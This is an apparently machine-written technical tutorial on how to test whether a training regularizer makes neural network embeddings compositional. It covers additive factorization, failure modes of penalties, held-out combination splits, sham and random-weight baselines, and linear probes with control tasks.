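# Testing whether a regularizer makes representations compositional: linear probes, low-dimensional plots and their limits

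## What a compositional representation is, and why a falling loss does not show one

Each layer of a neural network represents the input as a list of numbers. The list at a chosen layer is the input's embedding. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit in the layer, so an image of a red square might become a point in a thousand dimensions. Ordinary training does not fix where that point lies relative to the points for a red circle or a blue square, as long as the later layers can still produce the correct output.

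Inputs often vary in a few separate factors, such as colour, shape and size. Each factor has a set of possible values, and a combination picks one value for every factor ("small blue circle"). Six factors with ten values each have sixty values in total but a million combinations. No training set of ordinary size covers them all, so many researchers want a network to build its embedding of a whole from reusable representations of the parts. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) describes the main benefit as avoiding the combinatorial explosion that comes from treating every composed concept as distinct. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vision model that can represent a cow on a beach after being trained on cows and beaches only separately.

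A common way to encourage compositional representations is to add a regularizer, or penalty, to the training loss (the number that training tries to make small). This extra term favours some property of the network. A fall in the term during training is weaker evidence of compositionality than it seems, and a precise definition of a compositional representation helps explain why.

### A rule that takes parts to wholes

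The idea is older than neural networks. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, trace it through a century of philosophy of language, where the compositionality principle holds that the meanings of the parts, together with the way they combine, determine the meaning of a complex expression. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, carries the principle over to networks, following the logician Richard Montague. Let f be the network's map from inputs to embeddings, let x be a whole with parts a and b, and let ∗ be an operation that takes two embeddings and returns a third. Then f is compositional if, for every such x,

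f(x) = f(a) ∗ f(b)

Such a map is called a homomorphism, meaning that combining two things and then embedding the result gives the same vector as embedding each and then combining the vectors. This is demanding because the parts must be reusable. The vector for "red" in a red square must also work for a red circle, and the same ∗ must combine the parts in both cases. No image shows red without a shape, so we usually have to infer the part vectors. Andreas searches for the part vectors that best reproduce the observed embeddings and uses the remaining distance, called the tree reconstruction error, to measure how far the representation is from compositional.

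Most tests fix ∗ as addition. An additive factorization writes each embedding as a sum of one vector per factor value, for instance f(red square) = u(red) + u(square). Trager and colleagues prove two facts about embeddings of this kind. A set of embeddings factorizes additively exactly when the difference between any two of them does not depend on what the two inputs share, so that the step from red square to blue square is the same vector as the step from red circle to blue circle. The embeddings also span at most 1 + Σ(nᵢ − 1) dimensions, where nᵢ is the number of values of factor i. That comes to 3 for two colours and two shapes, and to 55 for the million combinations above. Vectors chosen at random in a large space will not fit into so few dimensions, which is what makes additivity a substantive finding where it holds. (The part vectors themselves are not unique. Adding some vector to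 both colours and subtracting it from both shapes leaves every sum as it was, and Trager and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the vectors within each factor to sum to zero, with one shared vector for the mean.)

There is also a theoretical reason to single out addition. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers factors with two values each and linear classifiers that gradient descent fits on a subset of the combinations. If the classifiers are right on every combination and give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset they were fitted on, the embeddings must factorize additively, and the steps that belong to different factors must be at right angles. Requiring identical probabilities is a strong condition, and the paper treats it as an idealization. A network that fails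 a test for addition may still have compositional structure, because it can satisfy Andreas's equation with another operation, such as multiplying vectors coordinate by coordinate.

The equation has an opposite weakness in that it allows any function as ∗, including an arbitrary table. Elmoznino and colleagues object to this and to the usual definition being yes-or-no, and propose a ratio instead. Let Z be all the embeddings together, and let K(Z) be the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. Suppose that this program first writes a short "sentence" of discrete symbols for each embedding, and then decodes these sentences, together called W, into vectors. Compositionality is C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W), where K(Z|W) is the length of the decoding part, including corrections for its errors. The ratio is high when the embeddings are complex but the decoding rule is short. A lookup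 table scores low because the rule is as long as the table, and a constant embedding scores low because there is little to describe. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the ratio has to be estimated. For embeddings whose symbols are not known in advance, the paper outlines a method but leaves its precise implementation to future work. The ratio is therefore more useful for defining compositionality than for checking a training run.

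### How a penalty enters training

A regularized network minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

where the task loss measures errors on the job at hand and the weight λ, which the researcher chooses, sets how much the penalty counts. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, use this form to train small language models on commands such as "jump twice". Their penalty is the homomorphism error, the squared error of a learned operator that predicts the embedding of a phrase from the embeddings of its words. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, penalise something else. They want every value of one coordinate to be able to occur with every value of another, so they build the full grid of such pairings and measure how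 far its worst-served point lies from the nearest real embedding.

Gradient descent will lower the sum by any route open to it. Some of those routes lower the penalty without producing a reusable part.

### Ways to a low penalty without the structure

The simplest way to lower the penalty without making the representation more compositional is to shrink all the embeddings. Suppose that the part vectors for a red square sum to (1, 0.6) and the actual embedding is (1, 1), for a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. If the network halves every vector in its embedding space, the prediction becomes (0.5, 0.3), the embedding becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the error falls to 0.04. The penalty has dropped by three quarters, but only the scale of the geometry has changed. If the next layer doubles its weights to compensate, the task loss stays the same. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*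 (2026) guards against a similar problem. Its penalty uses two matrices of derivatives, which record how an output changes with its content and with its style, and pushes the two sets of directions towards right angles. The paper divides this penalty by the squared sizes of both matrices, since training could otherwise reduce it just by making the matrices nearly zero. A squared-error penalty also needs normalizing, and dividing it by the total variance of the embeddings is usually enough.

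The extreme case of shrinking is collapse, where different inputs share one embedding. If all four coloured shapes map to (3, 3) and every part vector is (1.5, 1.5), each sum is exact and the penalty is zero. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their own penalty could be "trivially minimized to 0" in this way, and they counter it by also requiring the network to reconstruct its input or by keeping the variance of each coordinate above a minimum. A task loss that depends on both factors will normally rule out total collapse. Partial collapse is harder to notice. If the task needs only shape, a network can put red and blue squares together at (0, 1) and red and blue circles together at (0, −1). These embeddings are perfectly additive but no longer encode colour.

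*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) describes a recent case in which the main training objective pushes embeddings together without any added penalty. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the embedding of a hidden part of the input from the visible part. Several different words may fit the same gap in a sentence, and prediction gets easier if the encoder gives them similar embeddings, so the loss can stay low while distinctions between words disappear. In matched runs on 100,000 images and 100,000 sentences, the text embeddings ended up with fewer effective dimensions and pointed in similar directions, while the image embeddings stayed spread out.

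Passing the standard checks for collapse shows little about a representation's structure. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that preventing the loss of information does not determine how a representation arranges the information it keeps. For example, four points scattered at random over a plane have not collapsed, but they need not form any pattern.

A penalty with a learned ∗ can also fall because ∗ memorizes the representations. If the four coloured shapes are given random vectors, ∗ can be defined by a table with four entries: red ∗ square is the first vector, red ∗ circle the second, and so on. The error is then zero. Andreas proves that such an operation always exists when every input has its own description in terms of parts, and concludes that the evaluator must commit beforehand to a restricted kind of ∗. Uselis and colleagues give the same warning about the classifiers that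 read factors out of an embedding. With enough capacity, a classifier could use memorization to make any encoder that maps different inputs to different embeddings appear compositional.

Real operators fall somewhere between addition and a lookup table. The operator in An and Du is a small two-layer network that receives the embeddings of a word and a modifier. Its target, as the paper's equations define it, is the mean of those same two embeddings. If "jump" is (2, 0) and "twice" is (0, 4), the target is (1, 2). An operator that has learned to average its inputs gets this right, and would for any other two vectors. On that definition, a low error is compatible with almost any arrangement of the hidden states, so the paper's separate results on unseen commands deserve more weight than the drop in error.

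Memorization can also happen in the network being trained. An and Du draw their penalty batches from a fixed pool of pairs taken from the training set, which is a sensible way to save work but leaves the penalty unmeasured on the other combinations. Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes, and the pool contains 30 of the 100 combinations. A large enough network can adjust those 30 embeddings one at a time until they fit, and leave the other 70 where they were. If each of the 70 has a squared error of 1, the training curve reaches 0 while the average over all 100 combinations is 0.7. Task losses have had the same problem. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts the first results on SCAN, a set of navigation commands that Lake and Baroni published in 2018. Their models were almost perfect when training and test commands came from a random split, but very poor when the test required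 longer action sequences or new uses of words learned in isolation.

Finally, the structure may appear only where the penalty measures it. For example, a variational autoencoder encodes each input as a mean and a spread, then draws a random sample around the mean. Several methods penalise the total correlation of the samples, which is zero when the coordinates are statistically independent, but people who use the trained network generally take the mean as the embedding. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported that stronger regularization generally lowered the total correlation of the samples and raised that of the means.

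*Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) proves that the gap between the total correlation of an encoder's mean and that of its samples can be arbitrarily large. In its small example, one coordinate of the mean is a scaled copy of the other, with variances of 1 and 0.01, so their total correlation is infinite. The encoder adds noise of variance 0.01 to the larger coordinate and noise of variance 1 to the smaller. The correlation between the sampled coordinates is then only about 0.1 and their total correlation roughly 0.005, so the penalty is practically zero even though the two mean coordinates carry the same information.

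A representation can also be compositional at one layer and not at another. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, used no regularizer and gave their networks inputs that were already perfectly factorized. The task was to draw a blurred dot at position (x, y), with separate input units for x and for y, so an additivity penalty at the input layer would have been 0 throughout training. The training images included every x and every y but left out the combinations in one region. When asked for a dot in that region, the networks largely failed and drew several dots, superposing images from training. The later layers had mixed the two coordinates.

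### Two codes for four objects

It is hard to see what a test responds to when the data set is of realistic size. Four objects are often enough to show it: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. An additive code represents colour on one axis and shape on the other. A conjunctive code gives each combination its own axis, so no two objects' representations share a part.

| Object | Additive code | Conjunctive code |
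|---|---|---|
| red square | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| red circle | (1, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| blue square | (−1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Russin and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty meanings and a rule for joining them, while another might know a hundred unrelated facts, one for each sentence. The two speakers would agree on every sentence in the language. Evans thought one could still tell them apart by looking for structure in their internal states or, more practically, by introducing a new name in one sentence and seeing whether they understood it in others.

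Both codes in the table also give each of the four objects a different vector. A test for compositional structure should distinguish the two codes, and running it on these eight vectors is an easy way to check.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"The regularizer made the representation compositional" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that a simple readout can recover the factors, such as colour and shape, from the representation. The usual evidence is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor trained on the frozen embeddings to predict one factor, such as colour. High accuracy shows that colour can be decoded linearly from the embeddings, but not how the representation combines colour with shape.

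A stronger claim is that the embedding combines its factors using the same rule and the same parts for every combination. To support it, an evaluator can fix the kind of rule in advance, for the reason Andreas gives, then fit the parts on some combinations and predict the embeddings of others.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the regularity to produce its output. Testing this requires an intervention that alters only the part of the embedding that carries colour, to see whether the output changes as it should for a change of colour. Russin and colleagues argue similarly that a compositional analysis of a language does not explain how people understand it unless they actually use the compositional system when they speak and listen. The dot-drawing networks of Liang and colleagues received x and y explicitly in their input, combined in the most regular way possible, but still could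 not draw a dot at a new pairing of the two.

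## Designing the comparison before measuring anything

All three claims are about the regularizer's effect, so a high score from one regularized network cannot support any of them. The evaluator needs other networks for comparison, and should choose those networks, the data and the statistics before looking at any embeddings. Anyone who picks the layer, the λ or the test combinations after seeing the results will tend to keep the choices that favour the regularizer.

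### The grid and the combinations to hold out

The first step is to list the factors and their values, then write out every combination. For example, if colour can be red, blue, green or yellow, and shape can be square, circle, triangle or star, the combinations form a 4 × 4 grid of 16, with many images of each. Anything else that varies between images, such as size, should either become a factor or vary independently of colour and shape. If all the stars are large, a network could seem to recognize stars when it only detects size.

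The next step is to hold out whole combinations from training. A random split of the images would put some red squares in training and others in the test set, so a network that had memorized the 16 combinations one by one would pass. In *Complexity Induction* (2026), a network classified ten combinations of colour and shape with over 99% accuracy but never gave the right answer for two held-out combinations. This failure shows less about the embeddings than it seems to, because each combination was its own class and training never rewarded the network for choosing either held-out class. Scoring colour and shape separately is fairer, because the network has then seen every colour and shape label it needs.

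For the same reason, every factor value must appear in the training set. The split below ensures this and also reserves four combinations for validation, which is used to make choices such as the value of λ.

| | square | circle | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | test | validation | train | train |
| **blue** | train | test | validation | train |
| **green** | train | train | test | validation |
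| **yellow** | validation | train | train | test |

Each colour and each shape occurs in two training combinations. Shifting the pattern one column to the right gives another split, and across the four possible positions, every combination appears in the test set exactly once.

Keeping every value in training is not quite enough. Suppose that the training set contained red and blue squares and circles, and green and yellow triangles and stars. That is also eight combinations and it includes every value, but nothing links the two groups. If the embeddings are sums, we could add some vector to the parts for red and blue and subtract it from the parts for square and circle. No training embedding would change, but the prediction for a red triangle would. In the table, the training combinations determine the prediction for every other cell. For a red square it is

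f(red star) − f(blue star) + f(blue square)

because the star and the blue cancel. Uselis and colleagues describe a minimal design for k factors with n values each, which needs 1 + k(n − 1) combinations. On this grid that makes seven, for example all the red shapes and all the squares.

The choice of combinations also affects how hard the test is. When *Complexity Induction* changed the training labels, average accuracy rose to 70.8% on red circles but only 56.7% on yellow triangles, and the results differed again for another held-out pair. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared pairs of factors across several image datasets. Almost no architecture generalized properly to new pairings of shape and size, but new pairings of scale with object or wall colour caused much less trouble. If ordinary networks already get everything right on a split,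 a penalty cannot improve the result, so it is best to fix several splits in advance.

### Separate data for the penalty

The penalty, like the task loss, must not use the test combinations. An additivity penalty computed on red squares pushes their embeddings towards the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square", even if the task loss never includes a red square. Testing whether red squares are additive would then measure the fit to training data. Holding out some images of the training combinations also helps. If the network fails on those too, the problem is ordinary overfitting and not the new combinations.

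Two studies that used brain recordings to train networks separated their data in this way. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, penalised an image classifier when the similarities between its embeddings departed from similarities derived from mouse visual cortex. Training alternated between small labelled pictures for the classification task and pairs of images from another collection for the penalty. They then measured accuracy on noisy versions of the labelled pictures, where memorising the mouse similarities would not help. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, trained speech models to predict brain scans of people listening to 27 stories. They used 24 stories for training, two to decide when to stop training and one for testing. Splitting by story matters because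 neighbouring seconds of one recording are so alike that a random split would leak information about the test data into training.

### The same network without the penalty, and with other penalties

The most basic comparison is the same network with λ = 0. Both networks should use the same seeds, the numbers that fix the random initial weights and the order of the training data, and they should be compared at matching task losses. Suppose that after 10,000 steps the ordinary network has a task loss of 0.05 and the regularized one is still at 0.20. Any difference between their embeddings could then arise because the ordinary network has learned the task better. To account for this, the experimenter should save copies during training and compare the networks at the point where each first reached a task loss of 0.20, as well as at the end.

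Computing the penalty on a network trained without it is also useful. An experiment in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) did this with networks that learned arithmetic expressions such as "3+4". In the unregularized network, the penalty, a compositional loss, stayed steady while test accuracy rose to about 84%. So ordinary training did not lower the loss, and the network reached that accuracy anyway.

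A second comparison network gets a generic penalty such as weight decay, which penalises large weights and does not involve colour or shape. Many penalties help a network generalize just by limiting what it can fit. If weight decay produces the same improvement, there is no reason to attribute that improvement to the compositional term.

The sham penalty is a closer match. It has the same form and weight as the real penalty but uses shuffled part labels, so it works like a placebo. The two codes for four objects show what the shuffle does. An additivity penalty for them can be the squared length of

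f(red square) − f(red circle) − f(blue square) + f(blue circle)

which is 0 for the additive code and 4 for the conjunctive code. If we swap the labels of the two red objects, the additive code gives (1, −1) − (1, 1) − (−1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, −4), so its penalty rises to 16. The conjunctive code's stays at 4, as it would under any other shuffle. (Renaming every red object blue and every blue object red leaves the penalty unchanged, so this is not a sham. With four objects, 8 of the 24 possible shuffles have this flaw, though on a 4 × 4 grid practically none do.)

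Li and colleagues found that a sham penalty can account for part of an improvement. At the highest noise level, their ordinary network classified about 20% of the images correctly, and the network with the mouse penalty about 50%. A network trained to match a shuffled version of the mouse similarities also beat the ordinary one, but by less than the real penalty did. Without the shuffled version, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the mouse data. Moussa and colleagues ran a similar control by pairing their audio with shuffled blocks of brain scans, and the real scans still gave better results.

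The evaluator can shuffle the labels once or repeatedly. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) penalises a network's ability to predict fixed random labels, to discourage memorization. As a check, the paper drew new random labels on every pass through the data, which left nothing to memorize, and test accuracy no longer improved. With an additivity penalty, fresh shuffles on average only shrink the embeddings towards their mean, because the penalty above, averaged over all 24 shuffles of four objects, equals 4/3 of the summed squared distances from that mean. A single fixed shuffle is the better control, because like the real penalty it favours one particular arrangement. Running both would separate out the effect of shrinking.

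Scrambled labels can also be used after training to calibrate a measurement, as in control tasks for probes and tree reconstruction errors computed for random attributes. A sham penalty, by contrast, changes the network itself during training.

Even if a penalty clearly beats the sham, a simpler one might also have worked. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, re-examined the mouse penalty and found that its target similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with similarities between the images' pixels. When they replaced the mouse data with pixel similarities rounded to 1, 0 or −1, the networks were about as robust, over seven seeds, as those trained with the mouse data. So the structure of the target mattered, as the shuffled version had suggested, but it did not have to come from a brain. An evaluator could similarly compare a compositional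 penalty with a simpler one that pulls together the representations of images of the same colour, without requiring the representations to be additive.

### Random weights and the dead salmon

The remaining comparison network has the same architecture but random weights. The argument for including it comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number.

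The paper argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and collects cases in which a method "explained" a network with random weights. The methods include maps of which pixels matter to a classifier, probes, sparse autoencoders (which split embeddings into many features, most of them zero), searches for the circuit behind a behaviour, and techniques that match a network to a higher-level algorithm. Most of these cases come from earlier work, but the probing experiments are the paper's own.

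The clearest numbers come from an example about geography. An earlier study had trained linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's embeddings of their names, as a possible sign that the model contains a map of the world. Méloux and colleagues repeated this with Pythia-160m, a small open model, and compared it with 100 versions that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in every later layer. They measured R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe explains on places it was not fitted to. The word embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and still gave about 0.38 after passing through all the random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones at first, but by the end of the network the gap was far larger than chance could explain. Training therefore had a real effect in the later layers,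 but a comparison with guessing would have exaggerated it by including the geography already in the word embeddings.

Probes for sentiment, tested on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, easily beat guessing on every layer of BERT, an older language model. Accuracy trended upward in the later layers, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers stood out from the random versions.

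The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. For random weights, the test runs the whole analysis on B randomized networks and counts the number m that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, three of which match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The authors call this a low bar. They also want researchers to state exactly what they are explaining, report how uncertain the explanation is, and check whether a different explanation fits equally well. They argue that the fixes so far, such as restricting the capacity of probes, are themselves statistical remedies, which researchers have introduced case by case. This is their reply to the objection that better methods will fix the failures without these steps.

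*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomizes networks in three ways. It redraws all the weights with the mean and variance of the trained ones, redraws all but the word embeddings, or uses the model as it was before training. The last is the natural choice for testing a regularizer, because the untrained model shares the trained model's seed and only requires saving a copy at the start.

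A random-weights baseline also has limits, because random networks keep much of the structure of their input. In the extreme case, the input already has separate units for each colour and shape, so that a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0). A linear layer with any weights turns this into the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square. The random network is then perfectly additive, and no regularizer can make it more so. Images don't come with such separate units, but Uselis and colleagues still found some additive structure in an untrained image encoder. Sums of part vectors explained between 12% and 42% of the variation in its embeddings, depending on the dataset, compared with 40% to 60% for trained encoders. As in the trained encoders, directions were more similar within a factor than between factors, though the separation was weaker.

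If the regularized model scores the same as one with random weights, this shows only that training did not add to the structure, which could still be present and not an artefact. A higher score shows that training added something, but ordinary training might have done that without the penalty.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Result that would count against the regularizer |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, same seeds and task loss | Does the penalty change anything? | The ordinary network scores as well on held-out combinations |
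| Weight decay | Would any restraint on the network do? | Weight decay gives the same gain |
| Sham penalty | Do the real part labels matter? | Shuffled labels give the same gain |
| Random weights | Did training add to the structure of the input? | The regularized network scores no higher than an untrained one |

### Penalty weight, layer and seeds

Testing a single value of λ can mislead, because a weak penalty may do nothing and a strong one may ruin performance on the task. A sweep over values spaced by a factor of about three covers a wide range with few runs. *Beyond topography* (2025) used six values of λ from 0.1 to 3, alongside ten control models, to test a penalty that made neighbouring units in an image classifier have similar weights. The evaluator should report scores on the validation combinations for every λ, and if a penalty works as intended, these should rise with λ until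 performance on the task starts to fall. Li and colleagues saw robustness rise steadily as they strengthened their penalty.

The other penalties need to be tried at as many values as the real penalty. If the real penalty gets the best of six values and weight decay gets only one, the real penalty has an advantage unrelated to composition. Each value should be chosen using the validation combinations, and the test combinations should be used only once, after all the values are fixed.

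The evaluator should also name the layer in advance, usually the one the penalty acts on, plus a later layer if the claim is about the network's output. Méloux and colleagues show why with a random version of BERT and 300 film-review sentences. They correlated sentiment with the main directions of variation in each layer, deliberately without correcting for the number of tests, and some of the correlations were significant. With 12 layers and ten directions in each, for example, about six of the 120 tests will pass a 5% threshold by chance.

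Sometimes the penalty doesn't specify which layer to test. Li and colleagues used training to set how much each of five layers should match the mouse data, and one layer, usually the network's fifth, came to dominate. In such a case, the evaluator can choose a rule in advance instead, such as testing the layer with the largest weight. Results for other layers can still suggest new hypotheses.

The number of seeds also matters. In 80 runs of *Complexity Induction* that differed only in their random start, accuracy on held-out combinations ranged from below 0.1 to above 0.9. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.25, an average over five runs has a standard error of about 0.11, so a real improvement of 0.1 would be hard to see. Testing each network on thousands of images does not help, because it only makes that network's score more precise. The claim is about the penalty's effect on training,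 so each training run counts as one observation.

Pairing the runs by seed can remove much of this variation. Suppose three ordinary networks score 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, and their regularized partners score 0.50, 0.69 and 0.91. The two groups overlap heavily, but the differences within pairs are very similar, at 0.10, 0.09 and 0.11. Pairing only helps if seeds that score well without the penalty also tend to score well with it. This needs checking, because two runs from the same start can become very different during training. With several splits, the evaluator can first average each seed's differences across them.

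A common test for paired differences is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Moussa and colleagues used to compare their models before and after training on brain scans. It ranks the differences by absolute size and tests whether the positive ones hold more of the high ranks than chance would explain. If all n pairs favour the penalty, the two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, the smallest possible. For five seeds that is 0.0625, so they can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the improvement. Six seeds can reach it (0.031), but only if all of them favour the penalty, while ten can reach it even if one or two don't. The average difference and its confidence interval belong next to the p-value, because a tiny but consistent improvement can also produce a low p-value.

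The evaluator doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons if success requires the regularizer to beat all three of the ordinary network, weight decay and the sham, because a fluke in one test is not enough to claim success. A correction is needed if the evaluator tests several layers and claims success when any of them shows an effect.

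## Training linear probes and reading their accuracy

The weakest of the three claims about a regularizer is that a simple readout can recover each factor from the embeddings. To test it, the evaluator trains linear probes on every network in the comparison. Most of what researchers know about interpreting probes comes from work on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the method's most productive period to 2016–2019, when researchers used probes to extract syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from a layer's activations. High accuracy was easy to get, and much of the later work is about what that accuracy means.

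### Fitting the probe

The evaluator first freezes the network's weights, then runs every image through it and stores the embedding at the layer named in advance. The images of each combination go into three sets: one for fitting the probe, one for choosing its settings and one for testing it. On the 4 × 4 grid of colours and shapes, all 16 combinations appear in all three sets, so the test images are new but their combinations are not. (Leaving whole combinations out of the probe's training is a separate and harder test.)

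The next step is to standardize the embeddings by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the fitting images and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, if a regularizer had only shrunk the embeddings, the probe would need larger weights, which the loss below penalizes.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For K colours, it has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each colour k, and it gives an embedding z the probabilities

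p(k | z) = exp(wₖ · z + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z + bⱼ)

Fitting it to n embeddings zᵢ with colours yᵢ means minimising

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | zᵢ) + α Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives the true colours high probabilities. The second term penalizes large weights, and its strength α is separate from the λ used to train the network. The penalty is needed because, with 1,000 units and only 800 images, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones. The evaluator can try values of α from 0.0001 to 100, multiplying by ten each time, and keep the one with the lowest cross-entropy on the validation images. Every network should get the same search, and shape needs its own probe.

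Accuracy on the test images is only meaningful when compared with the majority-class rate, the accuracy from always giving the most common answer. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a linear probe on GPT-2, an older language model, to judge whether two phrases in a sentence refer to the same thing. The probe's accuracy was 81.21%, only 2.88 percentage points above the majority-class rate of 78.33%. On a balanced grid with four colours, the majority-class rate is only 25%.

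The test cross-entropy is worth reporting too, because a probe can usually pick the right answer and still assign poor probabilities. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) describes a probe that chose among four answers with 66% accuracy, about 41 points above chance. Its cross-entropy was 1.307, slightly worse than the 1.267 that comes from ignoring the embedding and always predicting each answer's base rate.

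### Both toy codes pass

Linear probes can classify colour and shape perfectly from either of the two codes for four objects. In the additive code, the sign of the first coordinate gives the colour and the sign of the second gives the shape. In the conjunctive code, the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) give both red objects a score of 1 and both blue objects a score of −1. The weights (1, −1, 1, −1) give squares a score of 1 and circles a score of −1.

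Probe accuracy differs between the codes only when the labels cut across both factors. Suppose we label the red square and the blue circle "A" and the other two objects "B". A linear probe with weights (1, −1, −1, 1) can read this grouping from the conjunctive code, but no linear probe can read it from the additive code. On the additive code, a probe gives the object at (x, y) a score of w₁x + w₂y + b. The scores of the red square and the blue circle add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the other two objects. Classifying all four correctly would require the first sum to be positive and the second negative. The best linear rule gets three of the four right, while logistic regression gives every object a 50% probability of being "A".

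| Labels | Additive code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| red or blue | 100% | 100% |
| square or circle | 100% | 100% |
| A or B | 75% at best | 100% |

The same thing happens on larger grids. If the embeddings are additive, a linear probe's score for an object is the sum of one number for its colour and one for its shape, which limits the groupings it can reproduce. There are 65,536 ways to divide the 16 combinations of a 4 × 4 grid into two groups. A linear probe can reproduce all of them on a conjunctive code, but at most 6,902, or about a tenth, on an additive code.

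### Why the probe is linear

A nonlinear probe would hide this difference. For example, a probe with two hidden units can compute max(0, x + y) and max(0, −x − y) from the additive code. Their sum is 2 for the red square and the blue circle and 0 for the other two objects, so the probe can decode the A/B grouping from both codes.

A nonlinear probe is still useful as a second measurement, because it can find information that a linear probe misses. For example, a network could put shape on one axis and the A/B grouping on another. Together these determine the colour, but a linear probe cannot recover it from them, while a probe with a hidden layer can. If only the nonlinear probe can read colour, the regularizer has not given colour its own direction.

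*Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on small sequence models. In one model, a linear probe scored 0.961, and adding a hidden layer raised the score only to 0.969. In another, the linear probe scored 0.560 and the nonlinear one 0.525, so the low score was not simply a result of keeping the probe linear. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes where possible and being cautious when only a nonlinear one succeeds, because a flexible probe may be computing the property itself from other features.

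### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a linear probe can memorize, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure how much in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to predict the part of speech of each word in English sentences, using 45 tags and the embeddings of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and having memorized its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

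| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The hidden layers, with 1,000 units each, improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points but made the probes far better at memorizing. With only ten units, the probe with one hidden layer still scored 97.2% on the real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, nonlinear probes were more accurate than the simplest kind, and Hewitt and Liang accept that an evaluator might prefer them there.

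Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The probe on the first layer was slightly more accurate than the probe on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first-layer probe relied more on recognizing individual words, which are easier to identify from that layer.

For coloured shapes, a combination of colour and shape takes the place of a word. The evaluator can assign each of the 16 combinations a random colour label and apply it to all of that combination's images, so that every red square might be labelled "yellow". If the code is additive, a linear probe cannot fit most such assignments. With only four objects, a random assignment would usually miss the difference, because a linear probe can also read 14 of the 16 possible two-label assignments from the additive code. It is then better to choose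 the A/B grouping deliberately.

A probe can reach high control accuracy even when the embeddings are nearly additive. For example, suppose we add a third coordinate to the additive code, equal to 0.01 for the red square and the blue circle and −0.01 for the others. Standardizing each coordinate enlarges this one to ±1, and a linear probe can then read the A/B grouping perfectly. Dividing the whole embedding by one number instead keeps the third coordinate small, and α then discourages the large weights needed to use it. The evaluator therefore has to measure the size of a departure from additivity directly.

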